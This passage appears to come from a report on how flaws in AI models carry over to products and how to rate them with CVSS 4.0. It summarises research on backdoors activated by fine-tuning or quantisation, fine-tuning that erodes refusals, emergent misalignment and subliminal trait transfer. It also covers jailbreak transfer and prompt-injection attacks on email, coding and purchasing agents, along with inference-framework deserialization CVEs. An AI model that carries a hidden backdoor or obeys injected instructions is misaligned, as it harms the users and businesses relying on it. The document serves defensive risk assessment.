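Testing a model before fine-tuning can miss flaws that appear only afterwards. In *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs* (2025), Gloaguen and colleagues produced models that behaved normally until somebody fine-tuned them on ordinary data, which activated the planted behaviour. A customer could test the downloaded model thoroughly, find nothing, and then activate the flaw by adapting the model to their own business.

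Refusals are much more fragile. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a widely used collection of harmless instructions. Its rate of harmful answers rose from about 5% to about 32%, and that of a small Llama 2 chat model rose from under 1% to about 16%.

How much a model's refusals weaken depends on the examples it is trained on. *What Is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) reports that a Llama 2 model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests after training on 100 carefully selected but apparently harmless examples, compared with less than 20% after training on random examples. Hsiung and colleagues (2025) found that refusals weakened more when the new data resembled the model's original safety-training data. Most companies can't check for that resemblance because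 developers rarely publish their safety data.

Fine-tuning can also introduce flaws that the original model lacked and that seem unrelated to the new data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not tell the user. The fine-tuned model gave hostile or dangerous answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions that had nothing to do with programming.

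Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not the surrounding software, so a product that runs vulnerable framework code still has the flaw after the model is fine-tuned.

### Quantisation, distillation and merging

Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. When done in good faith, it usually preserves behaviour fairly well. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) found that models stored at 4 bits per weight kept most of the trustworthiness of the originals, but that storing them at 3 bits reduced it significantly.

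An attacker can exploit the small differences that quantisation introduces. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira and colleagues (2025) built models that seemed harmless at full precision but misbehaved when quantised in GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers. In the strongest case, the rate of insecure code differed by 88.7 percentage points between the two versions. Because the flaw was not visible in the original, the people who run the quantised copy would be the first to see it.

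Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. After training on the numbers, a student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Students could also acquire harmful tendencies from filtered data that showed no visible sign of them.

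The effect generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models. This is one of the clearest cases where a flaw was not passed on, and it makes a model's base model worth recording. The limit applies only to hidden signals, because a student built on any base model can still learn a bad habit from examples that openly show it.

Merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models, usually by some form of averaging. This can dilute a backdoor that only one of them has. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora et al., 2024) reports that merging backdoored language models with other models reduced the success of attacks by about 75% on average. But *BadMerging* (Zhang et al., 2024) describes backdoors designed for image models that survived merging even when the attacker had supplied only one of the models. Merging is therefore a poor defence against attackers who anticipate it,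 though it may weaken other backdoors.

### Attacks that transfer between related models

An attack developed on one model often works on its relatives. Red-teamers developed the browser attacks in Anthropic's table against Opus 4.7, and some still worked on Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, at rates that varied from 0.28% to 2.64%. Of the 29 successes recorded for Fable 5.1, 20 were actually against Opus 4.8, the closest relative of Opus 4.7.

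Gray Swan's benchmark probably overstates how well a typical attack transfers between models, because the firm selected attacks that had worked on several. Models that had been targets in its competitions still tended to do worse than others, because participants had tailored their attacks to them, so Anthropic left those models out of its comparison.

Attacks can also transfer between models from different developers. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) describes jailbreaks developed on small open models that worked on GPT-3.5 more than 80% of the time but on Claude 2 only about 2% of the time. One of the open models had been trained on ChatGPT conversations, which may partly explain the difference.

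Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, tested that kind of explanation with 20 open models and 33 attacks. Jailbreaks transferred better between models that represented ordinary prompts in similar ways. Transfer also increased when the researchers made two models more alike by training one, the student, on harmless answers from the other, the teacher. This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation, and it suggests that a student model can share its teacher's weaknesses even if the training data contains no attacks.

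### Assumptions that need a test

Someone rating a product built on an unmodified model can assume that the product inherits the model's general susceptibility to prompt injection. Every model in these comparisons followed some injected instructions, and no developer has shown that adding tools removes the weakness. The rater can also assume that a known backdoor survives fine-tuning or quantisation. Wrongly assuming that either flaw persists leads to some unnecessary caution, but wrongly assuming that it has gone could leave a product open to attack.

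An attack's success rate in a chat window, on another surface or against a sibling model can help the rater decide what to test, but it can't replace a result from the product. Testing the product is particularly important for a builder who relies on the hosted interface and may not have the probes, system prompt or approval policy that the developer used in its own tests. The test should use the product's tools and settings, allow repeated attempts, and record which model answered.

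Anyone who claims that a protection has survived a change to the weights also needs to test the finished version. A company that fine-tunes its email assistant on years of harmless correspondence may weaken the assistant's refusals without noticing. If it then quantises the model to save memory, it should test the quantised copy, because that is the one its users will run.

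## The case for one worst-case rating at the source

The supplier of a flawed component usually publishes the first severity score, often before it knows which products are affected. One view is that the supplier should rate the flaw once, based on the worst use it can reasonably imagine, and that everyone who builds on the component should start from that score.

### Why start high

A supplier can't see most of what people build with its model. One that publishes the weights may never learn who runs them, and one that hosts the model can see the tools described in customers' requests but not the spending limit or approval step behind them. A severity score for the average deployment would be wrong for most products and far too low for the most powerful agents.

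Buyers also need a common severity score. A security team facing hundreds of new vulnerabilities can't investigate every one before deciding where to begin, and it can only compare scores that are based on similar assumptions.

The third argument is that a score that is too low does more harm than one that is too high. Users can spend some time investigating an inflated score and lower it, but many will never investigate a flaw that sits far down a queue sorted by score, and they will install the fix late. CVSS 4.0 follows this logic by assuming a working exploit until a user adds threat information. In its consumer guide, FIRST describes the vendor's score as one for an "unmitigated environment", which leaves customers to account for their own protections.

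### FIRST's rule for libraries

A library is code that other programs include to do a particular job, such as converting images. Its authors are in much the same position as a model's developer, since they don't know which programs will use it. In section 3.9 of the CVSS 4.0 user guide, FIRST tells analysts how to rate a flaw in one:

1. Assume the reasonable worst case among the programs that might use the library. An image converter would plausibly receive pictures from strangers over a network, through a program that doesn't check them first, so the analyst sets the attack vector to Network.
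2. If the library might run with either normal or high privileges, assume high privileges.
3. State these assumptions, where possible, alongside the score.
4. Rate every metric again for each product that includes the library. If a product opens only local files, its attack vector is Local. If it never calls the faulty function, its score is 0.

The rule predates version 4.0. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* already had a section on scoring libraries. The fourth step brings this view closer to its rivals than it first appears. Its supporters accept that products differ, but they want the worst-case number first and the corrections afterwards.

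FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) has a related rule that if an attack works only when the software is configured in a particular way, the analyst must assume it is. An analyst therefore can't lower a base score just because most users leave the vulnerable feature switched off.

A reasonable worst case still has to exclude some scenarios. When a vendor discloses no details, the NVD has assumed the worst and assigned a score of 10.0. By contrast, an analyst rating a library knows what the flaw is and has to guess only how people use the code.

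### Two ratings of Llama Stack

Llama Stack is Meta's open-source framework for building applications on its Llama models. Part of it listened for messages on a network socket and unpacked them with pickle, a Python format that can contain executable code, so anyone who could reach the socket could run commands on the server. The security firm Oligo reported the flaw, CVE-2024-50050, to Meta in September 2024.

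The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) gave the severity of CVE-2024-50050, a flaw in the llama-stack package, as "6.3/9.3". Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050* attributes the 9.3 to Snyk, a company that sells vulnerability-scanning tools, and Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting llama-stack package* (2024) does rate the flaw as critical. The 6.3 came from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which adds its own assessments to CVE records. Oligo attributes it to Meta, but the full record, in GCVE's *CVE-2024-50050* (2024), contains no score from Meta.

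The two numbers also come from different versions of CVSS. CISA's 6.3 is a version 3.1 score, and Snyk's score in that version was 9.8. CISA assumed that the attacker would need low privileges, such as an ordinary user's account, and would cause a low loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A score of 9.8 normally means that the attacker needs no privileges and causes a high loss of all three. Those values would give 9.3 in version 4.0, so they account for both of Snyk's scores. If Snyk used these values, the two scorers agreed about everything else, including that the attack worked over a network and required no action by a user. Raising the three losses from low to high increases CISA's score from 6.3 to 8.8, and removing the need for privileges raises it to 9.8.

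FIRST's rule supports the higher rating. The socket required no login, and an attacker who can run any command can read, alter or stop whatever the framework's account controls, which could be the whole server if that account has high privileges. In a separate field of the same entry, CISA itself called the technical impact "total", which is hard to reconcile with rating all three losses as low.

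The fourth step of the rule also applies when a builder has an outside service, such as AWS Bedrock, run the model in place of Meta's default code. Oligo Security found that the flaw did not affect these integrations, so a product that relied entirely on one of them would score 0, though the flaw scored 9.8 at its source.

The case is weaker evidence that a low rating delays repairs. Meta released its fix on 10 October 2024, about two weeks before the CVE record appeared, so the 6.3 rating could only have affected how quickly users installed it.

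### ShadowMQ

Oligo Security then searched other inference frameworks, the programs that run models on servers, for the same mistake. *ShadowMQ* reports nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. Developers had copied files from one project to another, sometimes line for line. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed code from both.

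A rating at the source does not apply to copies like these. The projects had copied the code instead of using a shared library, so Meta's patch could not fix the other frameworks and its CVE did not cover them. Each project needed its own identifier, score and fix. The table compares the ratings under version 3.1. The SGLang entry is for the same unsafe pattern, found later in a different part of that framework.

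| Framework | Attack vector | Privileges needed | Losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (CISA's rating) | Network | Low | All low | 6.3 |
| vLLM | Adjacent network | Low | All high | 8.0 |
| Modular Max Server | Local | None | All high | 8.4 |
| TensorRT-LLM | Local | Low | All high, with a change of scope | 8.8 |
| SGLang (2026) | Network | None | All high | 9.8 |

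Some of these differences come from the software. MITRE's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2025) explains that the vulnerable vLLM machines connect to a primary server and unpack what it sends. An attacker must first take over that server or redirect the traffic, for instance from inside the local network. This requirement supports the choice of Adjacent.

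Other differences look more like matters of judgement. NVIDIA's description in GCVE's *CVE-2025-23254* (2025) refers to an attacker with local access to the server, whereas Oligo described a network socket with no authentication. NVIDIA also decided that the damage spread beyond the framework, which raised its score from 7.8 to 8.8. Oligo wrote that the NVD had rated this copy 9.3, but the record has only NVIDIA's score. For Modular's copy, OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-60455* (2025) also lists the attack as local, but with no privileges needed.

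CISA rated the Llama Stack flaw 6.3 and the SGLang flaw 9.8, though both come from much the same mistake. Their descriptions may explain the difference. The SGLang description, in GCVE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026), specifies that an attacker needs no authentication, while the Llama Stack description mentions only that remote code execution may be possible.

An analyst who applied the worst-case rule might well have assumed a network attack for every framework. Oligo found thousands of sockets of this type open to the internet. Some were clearly on working inference servers, although the total presumably includes sockets opened by unrelated software.

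Sarathi-Serve and SGLang had no CVE for their copies of the flaw when Oligo published its findings. Sarathi-Serve, a Microsoft research framework, remained vulnerable, and SGLang's fixes were incomplete. For anyone who relies on published scores, an unrated copy is worse than one with a low rating, because it doesn't appear in the queue at all. CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure, lists SGLang 0.5.10 as the version that addresses the flaws reported in March 2026.

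A high rating doesn't guarantee a fix either. vLLM's maintainers declined to fix a flaw they had rated 8.0, because the fix was invasive and the vulnerable engine had been off by default for several versions. They advised anyone still using that engine to keep the machines on a secure network. The advisory from vLLM (2025) now lists 0.10.0 as the patched version.

### Applying the rule to a foundation model

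A foundation model isn't one of FIRST's examples, but like a library it does nothing until somebody builds it into a product.

An analyst applying the rule to the hidden-instruction flaw in deployments A to D would assume that strangers can send text to the model over a network and that the product passes it on unchecked. Some builder will give the model a mailbox, a command line and a payment credential with no approval step, so the analyst would also assume high privileges. An attacker could then read, alter or stop almost anything the product controls. The flaw would score 9.3 under version 4.0, or 10.0 if the analyst also found high losses in connected systems.

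The score depends on the tools the analyst assumes the model can use, so almost any flaw that lets an attacker steer the model's output would get the same score, whether the attacker hides the instruction in a web page, an image or a line of Morse code.

The attack's success rate makes almost no difference to the base score. FIRST has analysts rate complexity by the defences an attacker must get around, and explicitly excludes the number of attempts. An analyst could record that the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, but this would only lower the score from 9.3 to 9.2. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 would therefore get practically the same base score, although the stronger attacker in Anthropic's coding tests succeeded more than four times as often against Opus 5 as against Sonnet 5.

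The rating drops from Critical to High (7.9) if an analyst treats the model alone as the vulnerable system, finds no loss to the model itself, and counts the mailbox and bank account as subsequent systems. But FIRST says that when an attacker uses SQL injection to reach a database through a website, the database usually isn't a subsequent system, because the two share credentials. An agent that logs in to a mailbox as its user is in a similar position.

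The worst-case rule is useful for models only if "reasonable" excludes some deployments or some outcomes. Otherwise, nearly every steering flaw is Critical. Supporters of the rule could accept that, arguing that the owner of a powerful agent should investigate each flaw and that the owner of a chat window can always lower the score. But a security team couldn't use the ratings to decide which flaw to deal with first, and people who keep receiving alarms about harmless products may stop reading them.

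### Possible limits on "reasonable"

The supplier's documented uses are one possible limit on the worst case. Another SGLang flaw, CVE-2026-7301, shows why documentation can be a better guide than default settings. By default, the vulnerable component accepted connections only from the same machine, but Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang* points out that every serving example in the official installation guide opened it to the network. An analyst who looked only at the default would have rated the attack as local, while the published score of 9.8 matches the setup in the guide.

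For models, this limit excludes fewer uses than one might hope. The large developers sell their models for coding, browsing and operating computers, and they publish injection tests for those uses, so they could hardly call an agent with command-line access unforeseeable. The limit might exclude an agent with unlimited authority over a company's bank account. It also gives suppliers an incentive to discourage risky uses in their documentation, which would lower the score even if customers continued those uses.

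CVSS requires analysts to assume the vulnerable configuration, even if few deployments use it. vLLM's maintainers rated the flaw 8.0, although they wrote that they did not expect many users to spread a model across several machines in the way that exposed it. The score would have been 0 if they had considered only the most common deployments. If plain chat were a model's most common use, a score based on it would understate the risk to agents, whose owners most need a warning. Such a score would also have to change with the mix of uses, but a base score is supposed to stay constant.

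Section 3.3 of FIRST's guide instead tells analysts to count only a final outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve. It compares two flaws that reveal an administrator's password. In the first, a stranger gets the password from a web server. The analyst doesn't know whether the stranger can use it anywhere, so the analyst counts only a loss of confidentiality, and the score is 8.8. In the second, the attacker already has an ordinary account on the computer and can log back in as the administrator. The analyst therefore counts high losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, but the score is slightly lower, at 8.5, because the attack is local and requires an account.

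An analyst rating a foundation model knows that an attacker can change its output, but doesn't know whether any particular product has a payment tool. Under section 3.3 alone, the analyst would count only a misleading reply as the impact. With a low loss of integrity and no user action required, the flaw would score 6.9 (Medium), while under the library rule it scores at least 9.3.

The two sections are compatible if the analyst first uses the library rule to decide which product to imagine, then uses section 3.3 to decide what an attacker could achieve in it. If the imagined product has a command line, running commands is a direct result of the attack, like the login in FIRST's second example. Researchers have shown that hidden instructions can extract company documents and developers' credentials, so an analyst can be confident about those outcomes. Section 3.3 would exclude longer chains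 of speculation, such as assuming that an email contains a password, that the password still works, and that it opens the company's servers.

Documented use, including the supplier's own examples, seems the best of these limits for choosing the product, and section 3.3 then restricts the damage. A model sold for agents would still get a high rating, but the supplier could point to evidence for each assumption.

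### Several base scores for one flaw

Under section 3.10 of the guide, FIRST allows a supplier to give one vulnerability several base scores when the metrics differ between product versions, platforms or operating systems. For example, an attack might be easy on an old operating system and harder on a newer one with built-in protection. The supplier must specify which products each score covers and publish all the metric values behind it. If it gives only one score, it must give the highest.

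A model's developer could use this provision to publish a score for each of a few reference deployments. The sketch below uses version 4.0 to score A to D. It treats each whole product as the vulnerable system and assumes the attacker works over a network and needs no account. B, C and D start work automatically and act without approval.

| Reference deployment | User's part in the attack | Losses | Base score |
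|---|---|---|---|
| A: chat window | Pastes in the document | Low integrity (a misleading reply) | 5.1 (Medium) |
| B: email assistant | None | High confidentiality (the mailbox); low integrity in recipients' systems (false messages) | 8.7 (High) |
| C: coding agent | None | High losses of all three kinds, on the developer's machine and on internal systems | 10.0 (Critical) |
| D: purchasing agent | None | High integrity (false payments) | 8.7 (High) |

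The developer could publish such a table without knowing any customer's product, and a builder could start from the row closest to their own deployment. Buyers would still have common numbers to compare. Someone who read only the headline score would see 10.0, because FIRST requires that score to be the highest in the table.

The sketch depends on a loose reading of FIRST's rules, which don't list deployments with different tools among the permitted reasons for separate scores. FIRST also tells analysts not to let configuration affect the base metrics, so the developer would have to argue that a chat window and a coding agent are different platforms rather than two settings of one product. The scores also leave out some differences that matter to owners. B and D both get 8.7, although B leaks correspondence and D loses money. D's spending limit would not affect its score either, because FIRST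 excludes monetary losses from CVSS.

A supplier can publish a single score and still state the conditions under which it applies. Orca Security's *SGLang LLM Framework RCE Vulnerabilities* notes that the 9.8 for the March 2026 flaws applies when the affected feature is active. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026), which describes another SGLang flaw, rated 9.1, specifies that the feature must be on and the service reachable over the network. A builder who has never used the feature can tell from these notes that the score doesn't apply to their product.

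### Whether CVSS works for libraries at all

Critics object that the rule rests on a method that already fails for ordinary libraries. *CVSS 4.0 Released*, by the security consultancy Assured, calls CVSS "borderline broken" for libraries and for tools whose use depends on the user. It cites a flaw in curl, a data-transfer program, that first scored 9.8. After the head of the curl project complained publicly, the NVD changed the attack vector to Local, found no loss of confidentiality or integrity, and lowered the score to 3.3.

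Assured also criticises the 10.0 severity score given to the 2021 flaw in Log4j, a library that programs use to log their activity. Nobody rating the library could know whether a given program exposed it to the network or held anything confidential, so the scorers assumed the worst on both points. Assured suggests that FIRST could add an "Unknown" value, advise against scoring libraries at all, or make more use of multiple scores.

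The two examples don't support the objection equally. Log4j is a fairly good argument for starting with a high score. Attackers exploited the flaw on a huge scale, in programs whose owners often didn't know they contained the library, and a lower initial score could have delayed an urgent response. The curl score was a mistake even by FIRST's standards, which count only outcomes an attacker could confidently achieve. An analyst following them should not have found high losses of confidentiality and integrity where there were none. Marking a value "Unknown" would be more honest than guessing, but Assured isn't sure how that would affect the score, and a security team would still need to decide what to do about such a flaw.

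FIRST would answer the wider complaint by saying that the worst case is only the starting point, since each product that includes the library gets its own score. That works when somebody rescores, but Assured doubts that many organisations keep their environmental metrics up to date. If neither the builder nor the customer rescores, the owner of a plain chat window has a flaw rated 10.0 in the repair queue, even though it can only produce a misleading reply there.

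## The case for rescoring each deployment with CVSS

FIRST's consumer guide treats the base score as a starting point that the user has to complete with threat and environmental metrics. On this view, the 10.0 in the chat window's repair queue is unfinished, and nobody should base a decision on it until the chat window's owner has added those metrics.

The main argument for rescoring is that only the owner has the necessary information. FIRST gives the example of screens that show a company cafeteria's menu. The menu is public, a false menu does little harm, and if the screens fail, people can ask the staff what's for lunch. If the screens and the payroll system run the same faulty software, a vulnerability scanner will report the same base score for both. FIRST calls such scores correct but of little value for judging the effect on a particular organisation.

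Rescoring also leaves a record. An owner who lowers a score has to change a specific metric, and FIRST suggests documenting the reason and perhaps having a manager sign it. An auditor can then dispute the reason. FIRST labels scores to show how complete they are: CVSS-B uses only base metrics, CVSS-BT adds threat metrics, and CVSS-BTE adds environmental metrics as well.

### How CVSS 4.0 computes a score

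Scorers write a CVSS assessment as a line of text called a vector, which gives a short code for the value of each metric. Suppose the model's developer publishes a vector for the hidden-instruction flaw, with the coding agent (C) in mind. Its first five codes mean that the attack comes over a network (AV:N), has low complexity (AC:L), and needs no special conditions (AT:N) or privileges (PR:N), but that a user has to take an active part (UI:A). The next three codes record high losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the vulnerable system, and the last three record the same losses in subsequent systems.

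Deployment C scored 10.0 in the sketch of reference deployments because it started work automatically. In this case, a developer must import an outside project and accept a warning before the agent reads the hidden instruction. FIRST lists both importing a file and accepting a security prompt as examples of active user interaction.

With the threat and environmental metrics included, CVSS has about 15 million possible vectors but only 101 possible scores. FIRST therefore sorts the metrics into six equivalence classes, each with two or three levels, with level 0 the most severe.

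| Class | Metrics | Number of levels | C's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attack vector, privileges required, user interaction | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | Attack complexity, attack requirements | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Losses in the vulnerable system | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | Losses in subsequent systems | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | Exploit maturity (whether attacks or exploit code exist) | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | Losses in the vulnerable system, combined with their importance to the user | 2 | 0 |

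Classes 3 and 6 overlap and have only five possible combinations, so there are 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270 combinations in total. Volunteers from FIRST's CVSS working group compared these combinations with one another. According to FIRST's user guide, the group then ranked them with Elo, the method used to rank chess players from their game results. Five of the group's more than 30 members marked where they thought Medium, High and Critical should begin, and the group used the average of their answers.

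The result is a lookup table with one score for each combination. Debian's *constants4.py*, a copy of the table from a Python version of the calculator, gives 9.4 for C's levels, 100100. That is the score of the most severe vector with those levels, and the others usually lose a little. Debian's *cvss4.py* contains the steps, which work out as follows for C:

1. Count how far the vector is below the most severe one with the same levels. C is one step below it in class 1, because the user's part is active and not merely passive.
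2. Divide by the greatest possible distance in that class, which is four steps. The result is a quarter.
3. Look up the score one level down in the same class. The table gives 8.6 for 200100, which is 0.8 lower, and a quarter of 0.8 is 0.2.
4. Repeat this for the other classes, treating 3 and 6 as one, and take the average. C is at the top of its level in all of them, so the average is 0.2 divided by five, or 0.04.
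5. Subtract the average from 9.4 and round 9.36 to 9.4.

A class already at its lowest level has no score below it, so the average excludes it. The procedure doesn't apply if all six losses are None, in which case the score is 0.0 however easy the attack is.

FIRST intended the adjustments to be no larger than the experts' uncertainty about the ranking, so a difference of 0.1 between two deployments' scores means very little. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC* maps the six classes directly to Low, Medium, High or Critical, without a numerical score, because people often misuse such scores.

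### What the user can change

Each base metric has a modified version that overrides the supplier's value if the user sets it. Most of the examples in FIRST's consumer guide concern protections around a device. A firewall that blocks outside traffic changes the attack vector from Network to Adjacent, which lowers a score of 9.3 to 8.7. Adding an intrusion prevention system, restricted accounts, encryption, read-only storage and other protections eventually lowers the score to 1.0. The guide also recommends checking that each protection works before counting it in the score.

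Modified metrics can also raise the score, although the worked examples in the guide all lower it. FIRST's specification describes an organisation that grants administrative rights without checking who the user is. If a function normally requires high privileges, the organisation's analyst should change the privileges required from High to None, which makes the score higher than the supplier's.

With the three security requirement metrics, by contrast, the user records how much the organisation depends on the vulnerable system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. High means that a loss would probably have a catastrophic effect on the organisation or people associated with it, Medium a serious effect, and Low a limited one. FIRST treats an undefined requirement as High, so setting a requirement to High doesn't change the score, and setting it to Medium or Low can only lower the score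 or leave it unchanged.

The user can also record a danger to people by setting the modified integrity or availability metric for a subsequent system to Safety. This value ranks above High, and suppliers can't use it in the base score. FIRST reserves it for cases where an attack would predictably cause at least one major injury.

The Safety value could make a flaw serious even in a chat window. Suppose nurses use deployment A to summarise dosing instructions, and a hidden sentence changes the dose in the summary. With a low loss of integrity and the Safety value, A would score 7.8 (the table gives 8.3 for levels 102001, minus an adjustment of 0.49). Before using the Safety value, an assessor would have to decide that an injury was predictable, which is doubtful if the nurses check every dose against the original.

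### Adapting the coding agent's score

If the owners of A, B and D started from C's vector, they would have to change the values that don't fit their products. The table treats each whole application as the vulnerable system.

| | A: chat window | B: email assistant | C: coding agent | D: purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User interaction | Active | None | Active | None |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of the application | None, None, None | High, None, None | High, High, High | None, High, None |
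| The same for subsequent systems | None, None, None | None, Low, None | High, High, High | None, None, None |
| Levels in the six classes | Not needed | 001200 | 100100 | 001200 |
| Score in the lookup table | Not needed | 8.8 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| Adjustment | Not needed | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Final score | 0.0 | 8.7 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

The 0.0 for A depends on judging that a misleading reply is no loss at all. FIRST defines integrity as the trustworthiness and veracity of information, and a false summary is neither trustworthy nor true, though the owner could argue that the attacker has altered no stored data and that the user can compare the reply with the document. An owner who counts the reply as a low loss gets 5.1, the score A had in the reference table. The owner can't get a score between 0.0 and 5.1 without also changing the metrics that describe how the attack works, because the security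 requirements have no effect when every loss in the vulnerable system is low.

For B, the attack vector stays at Network and the privileges required stay at None, since anyone can send an email. User interaction changes from Active to None because the assistant reads new mail without waiting for the user. This makes the attack easier than the one on C, even though B's score is lower.

Confidentiality stays High for B, although the attacker may not get the whole mailbox. FIRST allows High when an attacker gets only some restricted information but the disclosure has a direct, serious impact, as with its example of an administrator's password. Integrity and availability fall to None because the assistant can't alter stored mail or stop the mail service. Its false messages cause a low loss of integrity in the recipients' systems.

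The table gives B's levels a score of 8.8. In class 3, B is three steps out of eight below the most severe vector with a high loss of confidentiality. The next score down is 8.0, which is 0.8 lower, and three-eighths of that difference is 0.3. Averaging over the four classes that have a lower score available gives an adjustment of 0.08. Class 4 is not among the four, so the false messages to colleagues don't affect the score.

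For D, integrity is High because the attacker can create a payment the company never approved. Confidentiality is None if the agent reads only public prices and can't see its payment credential. Availability is also None, since the agent still works after a false payment. If the payment used up the agent's budget, the owner might rate availability Low instead, which would reduce the adjustment to 0.05 and raise the score from 8.7 to 8.8.

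The security requirements allow some distinction between a purchasing agent with a $100 limit and one with a $5 million limit. FIRST asks how badly a loss of integrity would affect the organisation, and the owner of a payment system would almost have to consider the money at stake, even though CVSS doesn't count it directly. With the integrity requirement at Low, D scores 7.9 (8.0 for levels 001201, less 0.10), and Medium gives the same score after rounding. The two purchasing agents would therefore be 0.8 apart, and both would still be rated High severity.

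Setting all three requirements to Low reduces C's score only to 8.7 (8.9 for levels 100101, less 0.21). An owner who runs the agent on a disposable test machine with nothing valuable connected should change the loss ratings themselves.

### Starting from a low base score

Suppose the developer had published the 5.1 for a chat window instead. The owners of B, C and D would then have to raise it. B's owner removes the user's part in the attack, raises confidentiality to High, lowers the application's integrity to None and records the low loss in the recipients' systems. C's owner raises all six losses to High. D's owner removes the user's part and raises integrity to High. The scores are still 8.7, 9.4 and 8.7, because the modified values replace the developer's.

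Whether the supplier started high or low therefore matters only if owners fail to change a metric that differs in their deployment. Starting from the low base score, C's owner might raise the three losses on the developer's machine but forget the internal systems connected to it. C would then score only 8.6 (8.7 for levels 100200, less 0.11), which is High when it should be Critical. Starting from the high base score, A's owner might remove the losses in the application but forget those in subsequent systems. The chat window would then score 6.4 (6.5 for levels 102101, less 0.11) when it should score 0.0. A's owner might waste an afternoon as a result, but C's owner could postpone an urgent repair.

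The security requirements can't correct a low base score. Even if D's owner marked the integrity of the payment system as vital to the company, the score would still be 5.1. An owner who knows the system is important but doesn't know to change the modified metrics will leave the score far too low.

### What safeguards do to the score

An owner can also use the modified metrics to see how much a change to the product would help. Suppose the owner of B considers four changes separately.

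| Change to the email assistant | Modified metric | Table score and adjustment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | As above | 001200: 8.8 less 0.08 | 8.7 |
| Add a filter that looks for injected instructions | Attack complexity: High | 011200: 8.4 less 0.18 | 8.2 |
| Read only mail from colleagues' accounts | Privileges required: Low | 101200: 7.2 less 0.14 | 7.1 |
| Ask the user to approve anything it sends | User interaction: Active | 101200: 7.2 less 0.26 | 6.9 |
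| Close every route by which it can send data | No loss of confidentiality; no false messages to others; low loss of integrity from misleading summaries | 002201: 6.9, no adjustment | 6.9 |

The last two changes get the same score, although Anthropic's study of paid testers suggested that an approval step protects much less than removing the permission. CVSS has no value for how often people approve actions they should reject.

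The filter has a similar problem. FIRST allows High complexity for a web server behind an intrusion prevention system if the prevention system has a validated signature (a pattern that identifies the attack) for the vulnerability. An injected instruction has no fixed pattern, since an attacker can reword it or put it in Morse code. Persistent attackers usually got past Anthropic's probes in the coding tests, yet an owner who changed complexity to High because of them would lower the score by 0.5, the same reduction as for a filter that was almost never beaten.

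The ranking is still useful because it shows that the filter helps least. To bring the assistant's rating below High, an owner would have to limit what it can send or add an approval step.

### The model or the whole application

The scores above are for the whole application as the vulnerable system. If an assessor treats only the model as the vulnerable system, and the mailbox, computer or payment service as subsequent systems, the scores fall, as the worst-case rating at the source did.

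| Deployment | Whole application | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| B: email assistant | 8.7 | 7.8 (002101: 7.9 less 0.15) |
| C: coding agent | 9.4 | 6.4 (102101: 6.5 less 0.11) |
| D: purchasing agent | 8.7 | 7.7 (002101: 7.9 less 0.20) |

The boundary also determines whether the security requirements have any effect. They apply only to the vulnerable system, so if that system is the model and all the damage happens elsewhere, the owner of B can't use them to record that the mailbox is important.

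FIRST defines a system as computing logic with a coherent function and set of security policies, and says that a product serving a purpose from the consumer's perspective counts as one. This favours treating the whole application as the system, because the owner of B bought an email assistant and may not know which model it uses.

However, FIRST also says that a component serving only one product forms a single system with it, such as a database used only by a smart speaker. A hosted foundation model serves thousands of products, which is an argument for treating it as a separate system, while a private copy that runs only inside one company's assistant would be part of the assistant's system. Under this reading, a company could change a flaw's score by switching from the hosted model to downloaded weights, even if the assistant's behaviour and permissions stayed the same.

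The examples in FIRST's user guide mostly support the wider boundary. If a malicious document lets an attacker compromise other files through a simple PDF reader, FIRST counts no loss in a subsequent system, because the reader has no separate security domain. A coding agent that runs on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions is much like the PDF reader. Internal systems with their own access controls are better candidates for subsequent systems, as in C's vector.

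An owner who is rescoring a deployment seems better off drawing the boundary around the whole application, since the owner controls the tools and permissions and will suffer the loss. The model's developer has a stronger case for drawing the boundary around the model, but the developer's base score for the same flaw would then be much lower. Anyone comparing the two scores would need to know that they use different boundaries.

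### Network or Local

Another difficult choice is whether to score a hidden instruction in a document as a Network or a Local attack. In section 3.5 of its user guide, FIRST says a flaw in how a program reads documents is typically Local, even if the document arrived through a link to a website. Network and Adjacent are for vulnerabilities bound to the network stack, the software that handles a computer's network connections. Under this rule, an instruction in a document that the user pastes into a chat window is Local.

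In Section 3.12, FIRST classifies an attack as Local if one system receives the malicious data and passes it to a separate, vulnerable system, but as Network if the vulnerable system receives the data itself, as a browser does. An email assistant that collects its own mail is like the browser, so an attack through its mail is Network. If the assessor treats the model alone as vulnerable, the same attack becomes Local, because the mail software receives the message and passes it to the model. The assessor's choice of what counts as the vulnerable system can therefore lower the score twice.

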